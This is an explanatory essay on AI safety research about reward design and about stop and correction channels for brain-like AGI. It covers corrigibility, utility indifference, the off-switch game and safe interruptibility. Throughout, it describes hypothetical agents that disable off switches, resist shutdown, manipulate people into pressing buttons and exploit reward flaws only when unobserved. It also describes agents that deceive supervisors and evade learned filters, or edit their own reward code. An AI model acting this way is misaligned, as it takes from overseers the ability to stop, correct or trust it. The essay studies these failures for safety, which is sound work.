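| Rule for combining the scores | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 1.3 | 5.05 | B |
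| Multiply them | 0.40 | 0.25 | A |
| Multiply them, with B's usefulness raised to 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | B |
| Reject plans with honesty below 0.5, then add | 1.3 | Rejected | A |

Byrnes thinks adding the usefulness and honesty scores is probably a bad idea, and prefers strongly diminishing returns or minimum thresholds. Multiplying the scores has diminishing returns, but a big enough gain in usefulness can still outweigh almost any dishonesty. A minimum threshold for honesty prevents that, provided the honesty score is accurate.

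A learned predictor's accuracy depends on its teaching signal, and Byrnes illustrates the difficulty of getting that signal right with a predictor for "human flourishing". The AGI watches YouTube videos that people have labelled second by second, marking good examples of flourishing and moments when someone says "human flourishing". Trained on these labels, the predictor would probably come to respond most strongly to the AGI's own concept of flourishing, if it has one. The programmers then stop training the predictor and reward each of the AGI's thoughts according to how strongly it activates the predictor.

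Byrnes thinks this plan might work, but he has several objections. The AGI's concept of flourishing would be a loose set of associations, and no possible future would match it perfectly. A very powerful AGI that looked for the best match might stop society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. Or it might replace people with an endless computer game about simulated people, if that matched better than anything it could do with real ones.

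The videos also show other people's behaviour, not the AGI's own. An AGI trained on clips of Alice deceiving Bob might learn to object to deception by anyone, when the programmers wanted it to avoid deceiving people itself. Byrnes considers the broader objection very dangerous, because the AGI might take drastic steps to stop humans deceiving each other. One reader suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself, but people would label any lie they failed to notice as honest.

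Programmers would also have to decide when to stop training the predictor, a dilemma Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If they keep supplying labels, the AGI may eventually invent technologies or find situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. If they stop, the AGI's concepts will go on changing, and the fixed predictor may come to respond to something other than what it was trained to detect.

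Inspecting the AGI's concepts directly might help, but Byrnes warns against relying on it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he accepts that researchers might eventually understand any single entry in the AGI's knowledge, but there would be millions of entries, and they would change as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study them could also lose to a less careful competitor.

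### Rewards with set points

An agent that earns a reward for every solar panel it makes never has enough solar panels. With a set point, too many would be as bad as too few. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that rewarding falls in drive keeps an agent near its set points now fits into a more general theory. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats regulation as the problem of finding the policy $\pi$ that minimises

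$$E\,\lVert c_0 + G^{\pi} \rVert_p^{\,q}$$

Here $c_0$ is how far each variable starts from its set point, and $G^{\pi}$ is the total change that the agent's behaviour produces. The double bars give the remaining distance, and $p$ and $q$ set how much weight large and small deviations get. The reward that turns this into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem is the one Keramati and Gutkin designed. An agent that maximises this reward therefore solves the regulation problem, provided it can track its current deviation.

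The theorem applies to the variables as the agent measures them. If the agent's only sensor is a thermometer, warming the thermometer works as well as warming the room. The theorem also takes the set points as given, so it can't show that they are good for people.

A limited goal also does not always limit the effort an agent will make. If an agent keeps a room at the right temperature 99 per cent of the time, and could reach 99.9 per cent by taking control of the building's power supply, it still has a reason to do so. A set point does limit what the agent can gain, here to the last 1 per cent, so a modest penalty for taking control could be enough to prevent it, whereas no fixed penalty is sure to be enough if the reward is unbounded.

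*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes set points for an AI agent's internal condition, including its energy, heat, mechanical strain and uncertainty. A factor $\lambda$ sets how much deviations from these set points count against the task. The paper suggests that this could stop task success from compensating for severe internal instability. But if the agent's total reward is the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the deviation, a large enough task reward can still compensate, just as usefulness outweighed dishonesty in the table. The set points also protect the machine rather than the people around it, and an agent that values its own condition may have a reason to resist being switched off.

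Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built safety tests around set points, diminishing returns and resource sharing. In *BioBlue* (2025), a related set of tests, language models could generally keep one variable near its target, but with several targets they often drifted into maximising one variable without limit and neglecting the others. This shows that a model can appear to understand a limit and then stop following it during a long task. Because the models received their goals as text, the results don't show how models trained with bounded rewards from the start would behave.

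Another experiment did train agents with set points. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. An agent with high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, and stayed there until it was fed. An agent's drive was about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy.

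The agent that controlled the food rarely shared it when its drive included only its own energy, whether or not it could observe its partner's energy. It learned to share when half of its partner's drive counted towards its own, so that a hungry partner added about 1.5 to its drive. With this shared drive alone, it passed food often and indiscriminately. When it could also observe its partner's energy, it passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

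In a later version, the agent had to infer its partner's need from an "expression". It first learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then applied this to its partner. On a small grid where it had to carry the food, both agents survived for about 350 steps if it could only infer the need, 2,147 if the inferred need affected its drive, and over 2,600 if it also received information about its partner as an input. An agent with a shared drive kept both alive for 1,628 steps even when its method for reading expressions was random and untrained. Good behaviour in such a simple world is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood another's need.

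### Copying human social drives

The shared drive in these experiments is a simple form of what Byrnes calls *Sympathy Reward*, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* applies when the other person's feelings are about oneself. Byrnes thinks it leads people to seek admiration, follow norms and eventually take pride in their own conduct. When designing an AGI, he would leave out the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

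In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two "sketchy" kinds of alignment plan that he has had in mind since at least 2022. One is to give the AGI a particular desire, as with the flourishing predictor. He is now more hopeful about the other, which starts from human social drives. Its main attraction is that people sometimes care about one another, and on his theory their reward system makes this possible.

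A fixed circuit can't reward compassion on its own, because it can't detect a distant friend's feelings. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the problem using the fear of spiders. An innate detector can respond to a large spider in view, but not to the knowledge that one is nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain avoids this with a learned predictor that can trigger real rewards and punishments.

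For compassion, innate detectors of faces, voices and touch would train a predictor to recognise when another person is present. The predictor would learn only while those detectors were active, but would still respond to thoughts about people at other times. A friend's absence would therefore not cause the extinction that would otherwise teach someone to ignore the friend's suffering. This also partly resolves the dilemma about when to stop the labels, because learning pauses when reliable evidence is missing and resumes when it returns.

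Copying these drives into a powerful AGI could still go badly wrong. Sympathy Reward alone might lead it to put everyone on a heroin drip. If it wanted approval too much, it might brainwash people into admiring it. It might have sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or have none for people. Human honesty may depend partly on the risk of being caught, and a machine far more capable than its supervisors would face little of that risk. Byrnes thinks pride in being honest can survive without that risk, but only if it develops in the right way.

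Byrnes would build such pride on a desire that isn't social. Someone who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being an expert. Similarly, an AGI that disliked being confused might come to take pride in finding the truth and explaining it. He prefers this to rewarding the AGI for winning the approval of chosen people, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. He says he expects even this plan to fail, but likes the alternatives less.

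There is little direct evidence for these proposals. Byrnes describes his account of the human circuits as a sketch and asks for wiring maps and experiments to test it. The essay in Asterisk mentions circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and others that control mating. These circuits suggest that social behaviour has an innate basis, but a mouse can want company without caring how its companion feels. The essay proposes comparing related species with different social instincts, which could require large brain-mapping projects and take many years. It concedes that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not help with a superintelligence.

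### No sensor for intentions

The innate signals described in earlier sections begin with something a cell can detect, such as irritation of the eye or sugar in the gut. No sensor detects what a person intends or whether a statement is honest. Byrnes points out that a negative reward for lying is, in practice, a negative reward for getting caught. If each lie adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 5, lying raises the expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent, and a more capable liar can lower that chance.

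Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the AI does and the effects of its actions, not on what it is thinking. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do harm. The argument is persuasive about which behaviour such rewards favour, but it doesn't show that every learner will discover that behaviour or generalise from small deceptions to large ones.

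The human brain has no sensor for intentions either, so people infer them from faces and voices, which they often misread. But people have similar bodies and feelings, so each person can use their own experience as a guide to someone else's. Yoshida and Man gave their agents the same advantage by making both produce expressions in the same way. An AGI might never have felt hunger or pain, so it would have to learn what human expressions mean from labels or from the way people behave.

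Even a signal that is easy to detect can occur without the outcome it evolved or was designed to promote. Saccharin provides sweetness without the energy that usually came with it, and contraception allows sex without offspring. The following table compares some of these cases with rewards that people might design.

| What triggers the reward | What the reward is meant to promote | How a learner can separate them |
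|---|---|---|
| Sweetness on the tongue | Getting energy | Use saccharin |
| Sex | Having offspring | Use contraception |
| Code passing its tests | Working software | Replace the tests with ones that always pass |
| A person's approval | Real help | Flatter the person or hide mistakes |
| A match to videos of flourishing | Lives that go well | Make a simulation that matches better |

People can also do the reverse and refuse a reward. Many avoid addictive drugs because they expect addiction to be bad, even though the drugs would be rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes their own reward system. Most people would call this wise, but Byrnes asks readers to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function and whose agent now edits it to suit its learned goals. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the agent is acting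 on its learned values rather than on the reward.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a general argument from these two gaps. Developers can't fully capture their intentions in a learning objective, and training can't reliably give a model even the objective they wrote. The paper concludes that we should expect a general-purpose agent under strong pressure to optimise to pursue the wrong goals. People have both gaps too, yet most still eat real food and many have children. How bad the result would be for an AI depends on how strong the pressure is and how large the gaps are.

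### Could designers tune a reward as evolution did?

Survival and reproduction come too late to guide an animal's learning, so evolution produced intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play and exploration. Programmers also add intermediate rewards when success is too rare to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that adjusting these rewards by trial and error can lead to overfitting, in which a reward works in the conditions where designers tuned it but not elsewhere. Evolution's rewards have the same weakness, since saccharin tastes sweet but provides no calories, but natural selection tested them on vast numbers of animals over many generations. The failures usually harmed only those animals and their young. A mistake in a powerful AGI's reward could harm everyone, and designers might not get another chance to correct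 it.

Some tuning of an AGI's innate drives seems unavoidable. Byrnes notes that people differ in the strength of their innate drives, and that those at either extreme often have serious psychological problems. He doesn't know how anyone could calculate the right strengths without experiments. But test results might not carry over to the real world. For example, an AGI might show compassion to the other AIs in its test environment but not to people.

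One reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested using a computer to search for good rewards in simulated societies of agents. Byrnes replied that searching through a hundred adjustable settings doesn't help if every combination produces a dangerous AGI. Researchers first need a theory that identifies a set of rewards with some good ones in it. Another reader observed that designers can pause training, look inside the system and change it, whereas evolution could not intervene partway through a child's development.

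### How language models get their rewards

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, and most first learn by imitating enormous amounts of human text. Reinforcement learning then makes some kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. It may also come from another model that judges answers, sometimes against the company's written principles, as one reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes.

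An automatic check resembles an innate detector because it can respond only to certain fixed triggers. A model that judges answers is closer to a Thought Assessor, since it can recognise concepts such as honesty that nobody could define in code. But it relies on people's judgements or written principles instead of a signal from the hypothalamus, and neither can reveal a lie that the judge fails to notice. Designers of language models therefore already face the problem of the missing sensor.

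Byrnes does not think language models' progress so far solves the problem of brain-like AGI meeting its goals in unintended ways. If someone asks a language model to remove the memory leaks from a file, it will usually not delete all the code, even though that would technically meet the request. Byrnes credits this mainly to imitation, because the model has learned how people respond to such requests. A brain-like AGI would learn mostly from its own reward, without first learning to imitate people in this way. He thinks the danger would also apply to future language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

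The case for brain-like AGI rests partly on how efficiently people learn. Byrnes compares a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with companies that have spent 15 years and billions of dollars on self-driving cars. His critics answer that learner drivers also draw on what evolution provided and more than a dozen years of learning about the world. People have also spent a century redesigning roads, signs and cars to suit human abilities. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the brain's reward system explains the difference. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, though Byrnes thinks much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

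In early 2026, Byrnes still thought language models were far from being able to found a company and grow it into a large business without human help. They have improved quickly since then, which makes it riskier to assume that AGI will need a different design. The Asterisk essay accepts that if sufficiently advanced language models are enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to teach AI safety. The reader who described how language models get their rewards is less willing to separate language models from Byrnes's model. That reader thinks researchers mostly study how a few existing rewards affect language models, and should also try different ones.

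## Designing an override channel for brain-like AGI

An *override channel* lets a fixed circuit or a person replace an artificial learner's output with a different one. People might want one to correct the learner or to stop it. A correction should change what the learner does next time. A stop halts the machine for now, perhaps because somebody is standing in its way, and should not change its incentives.

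In Byrnes's model of the brain, any override that differs from the predictor's guess also corrects the predictor. This works well for controlling digestive enzymes, but it would make a poor emergency stop, because a learner that loses reward whenever someone stops it can learn to prevent the stops.

### A robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, because fetching matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. If the robot includes the shutdowns when it estimates the value of going outside, it gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so it learns to stay indoors. If it leaves them out, the value is still 1. The owner wants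 the second result because the shutdowns aren't part of the job.

A learner with Byrnes's valence circuit would stay indoors. If fetching a box produces an override of 1, a shutdown produces an override of 0, and the two are equally likely, the average next override after going outside is 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to change the robot's behaviour instead of its task. When someone presses the button, a separate *interruption policy* chooses the robot's actions for a while, and the robot learns from them as if it had chosen them itself. The aim is for the robot to behave as though nobody will ever stop it again, however often people have stopped it.

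Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Once outside, the robot can carry a box (worth 1) or halt (worth 0), and a stop forces it to halt. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard temporal-difference methods, both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

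Here $s'$ is the new situation. Q-learning uses the best action available there, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the robot actually takes next, which in the rain is always to halt. The table leaves out discounting and random exploration.

| Method | How it values going outside | Value | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | 1 | Go outside |
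| Sarsa | By the action that really follows | 0.5 | Stay indoors |
| Safe-Sarsa | By the action the robot's own policy would choose | 1 | Go outside |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward it ends up with | 0.5 | Stay indoors |

Safe-Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's small modification of Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that get the most reward, so anything that changes the total reward, including being stopped, affects which variants are favoured.

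*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether a method is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is not. But Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that a version of Sarsa that still learns on-policy leaves out the stops just as Q-learning does. The difference depends on the exact quantity that a method's estimates converge on, not on whether the method is off-policy.

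### The conditions on a harmless stop

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every situation. A button that always worked in the rain would violate the last condition, and the robot could never learn what carrying a box in the rain is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random, less and less often. In one of their schedules, the chance of failure at step $t$ is $c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is at most 1. With $c' = 1$ and natural logarithms, a press would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c'$ makes the button more reliable but slows the learning. Occasional failures may be acceptable when the only risk is that the robot gets wet, but they are hardly acceptable in a machine that could kill someone.

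Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every episode in which somebody pressed the button is also likely to bias the learner. Suppose the robot would slip in the rain and break the box, for a reward of −1. If a person always stops it when it rains and the programmers delete those episodes, the robot learns only from dry days. It then values going outside at 1, although without the stops it would average 0. Setting the learning rate to zero during a stop, as Byrnes thinks the brain does when attention suddenly shifts, would have the same problem.

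The result also depends on how the software records a stop. Langlois and Everitt trained agents in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The supervisor and the whisky both replaced actions the agent had chosen, and neither training method distinguishes between these causes. An agent can learn to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone only if its designers record the supervisor's halts as changed actions and the drunkenness as a change in the world, so they have to decide in advance which losses of control the agent should try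 to avoid.

Another drawback of leaving out the stops is that the learner never prepares for them. If the warehouse shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, a robot should put its box down at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled stops like this may need a completely different solution.

A learner that doesn't adapt to overrides can make flaws in its reward easier for designers to see. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could earn an extra point on a task, in simulation or in reality, by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the real task, a supervisor simulated the agent and, if it exploited the flaw, aborted the task and gave it a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept catching it. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. The Q-learning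 agent earned less, but its designers could see what was wrong with their reward. It also learned nothing from being caught, which is the drawback of using overrides only to stop an agent and never to correct it.

### When the learner can plan

Q-learning doesn't interfere with the button because of a gap in what it learns. A brain-like AGI would also have a model of the world that includes people and buttons, and could work out what happens when someone presses one. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes argues that it would plan around its programmers, much as people pack a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed. Developers now fix a misbehaving agent by turning it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to produce ever more impressive systems, until an agent plans well enough to get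 around it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the property that would prevent this. A *corrigible* agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

They doubt that penalties for deception would produce such an agent. If deceiving people still serves its goal, the penalty gives it a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this approach to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to deceive.

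Even a shutdown button is hard to design. Suppose the agent gets a fixed amount of utility for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The agent benefits from preventing the press if that amount is too low, and from causing it if the amount is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button itself might do something harmful to frighten people into pressing it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had looked for a way between these. His example was an AI under guard by someone with a finger on a detonator, which might try to seize the detonator unless it were somehow indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, $U_N$ is the utility of the agent's normal task and $U_S$ is a utility that rewards shutting down. If somebody presses the button after the agent has taken action $a$, the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$, where

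$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so it won't give up even a tiny amount of utility just to make a press more or less likely.

The compensation also creates problems. Suppose the agent writes software for a building site's heavy machinery, and software that responds to the button takes slightly more effort to write. The agent will then write software that doesn't respond to it. $U_S$ may be very low if the machinery runs out of control, but $f$ fully compensates for that loss, so only the difference in effort affects the agent's choice.

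The agent can also gain by managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10, and the compensation would give the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem, but considered the problem with the machinery harder.

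Koen Holtman's 2020 design belongs to the same family and adds an input through which people can keep revising the agent's goals. Such methods can remove the agent's incentive to control the instruction, but they don't by themselves give it a reason to keep the channel working. Indifference therefore works better for stopping an agent than for correcting it, since someone who wants to correct the agent next year will need the channel to still work then.

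*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes the reverse, giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would turn itself off. The obvious objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an AI has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button. The 2024 paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

### A reason to wait for the human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

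Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 8, because the person will approve the good plan and veto the bad one. If the person instead makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

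$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e$$

The robot should therefore wait if the person is wrong less than a third of the time. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth exactly 4, waiting is worth only $4(1-e)$, so any chance that the person is mistaken is a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

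Later work has concentrated on the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) starts from the point that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The proof doesn't show that uncertainty is enough. Uncertainty also tends to shrink as a robot learns. That does no harm if the robot has learned the right thing, but a robot that is confident but wrong no longer has a reason to let the human switch it off.

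Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong question. For example, an agent might aim to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and be unsure only how to do it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Byrnes has a more practical objection to the broader approach behind the game, which is to have a machine learn a person's goals by watching and interacting with them. He says the approach describes what designers want but doesn't supply a reward that would produce it. A brain-like AGI learns all its concepts, so somebody would first have to connect "what this person wants" to the right one.

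The game also treats a button press in the opposite way from Orseau and Armstrong. In the game, being switched off is evidence that the plan was bad, and the robot should learn from it. In the warehouse, someone presses the button because of the weather, so the press shouldn't change the value the robot assigns to fetching boxes. A robot that applied the game's reasoning too broadly could conclude that its owner doesn't want the boxes. Since the same press can mean either thing, separate controls seem sensible, one that teaches the robot and one that only stops it. People would sometimes use the wrong one, and a planning agent might try to avoid both, but at least learning would not depend on inferring why somebody intervened.

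### What to borrow from the brain

The brain's simplest overrides have triggers that don't depend on what the animal believes. A rabbit blinks at a puff of air whatever it has learned about tones. A learned detector can recognise many more kinds of danger, but it makes mistakes that another learner can find. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its own actions. For the most important stops, a simple trigger such as a limit on speed or force may be safer than a learned one.

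Thompson's rabbits kept their reflex blink even after they had lost the learned one, because the reflex takes a separate path. A stop signal should likewise reach the motors or the power supply without passing through the network it is supposed to stop.

However, brains do not keep the two paths completely separate. Learning can suppress a mouse's escape from a looming disc, and a rat's expectation of a shock weakens the pain signal that would otherwise teach it. Both effects are useful to an animal, but in an AGI they would let the learner weaken its own override. A correction channel may need such a connection, because something has to subtract the prediction to get the error. Designers could leave the connection out of a stop, which doesn't need it.

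A correction channel also needs regular use. In Byrnes's model, a mistaken but steady prediction can last until the next override, and stopping the system without training the predictor would not correct it. If each override removes a tenth of the remaining error, it takes 22 overrides to remove 90 per cent. A supervisor who intervened once a week would need about five months, or longer if the same kind of mistake did not come up each time.

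Byrnes also sees a faster way to intervene. If an AGI judged its plans by combining separate scores, such as one for curiosity and one for altruism, its programmers could change the weights, and its preferences would change immediately, without relearning. Nausea does something similar to people when it makes even the thought of cake unpleasant. Byrnes likes this feature but isn't sure how to use it, because the programmers would still have to know when the AGI's plans had gone wrong.

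### Where a supervisor differs from a reflex

Because of that difficulty, the comparison with reflexes begins to fail. A harmful plan, unlike a puff of air, may look harmless until it succeeds. Byrnes points out that people can't always judge whether an AGI is doing the right thing, let alone for the right reasons. An agent that expects correction also has a motive to keep its supervisors from noticing anything, and the blink reflex involves no such motive.

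People are also slow. A reflex takes a fraction of a second, but a supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. In that time, a fast program could take thousands more steps. Making the AGI wait for approval, as in the off-switch game, solves this but slows the AGI to the speed of the person who checks its plans.

Designers must also decide what the override should make the machine do. Closing an eye for a moment is almost always harmless, so evolution could attach one fixed response to the trigger. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if somebody presses the button while the agent is putting up a building. Halting all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to stay active for days. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption policy can do more than halt the machine, such as making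 a robot step back from a cliff, but someone has to write the policy before the emergency.

The largest difference may be that an animal can't rewrite its brainstem, while an AGI, as software, might find a way to edit the code that produces its rewards and overrides. Better security would help, but Byrnes thinks that even on a perfectly secure computer an AGI could probably influence its own learning by choosing what to think about.

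People already do a mild version of this. Most can't cry on command, but some can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain. In Byrnes's model, the thought activates a learned predictor for crying, and the hardwired circuit defers to it. An AGI might similarly avoid activating a predictor for "this could hurt someone" by thinking about a plan only in terms that the predictor had learned to rate as harmless. An override that relied on that predictor would then fail to trigger.

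Byrnes thinks it is unrealistic to make such manipulation impossible for a very capable AGI. He describes a "terrifying handoff" between two kinds of safety. Early in training, the AGI has no wish to be corrected but is too incompetent to interfere. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it has to accept correction willingly. Most of the teaching through the override channel would therefore have to happen before the AGI can resist it, and nobody knows how to tell from outside when it can.
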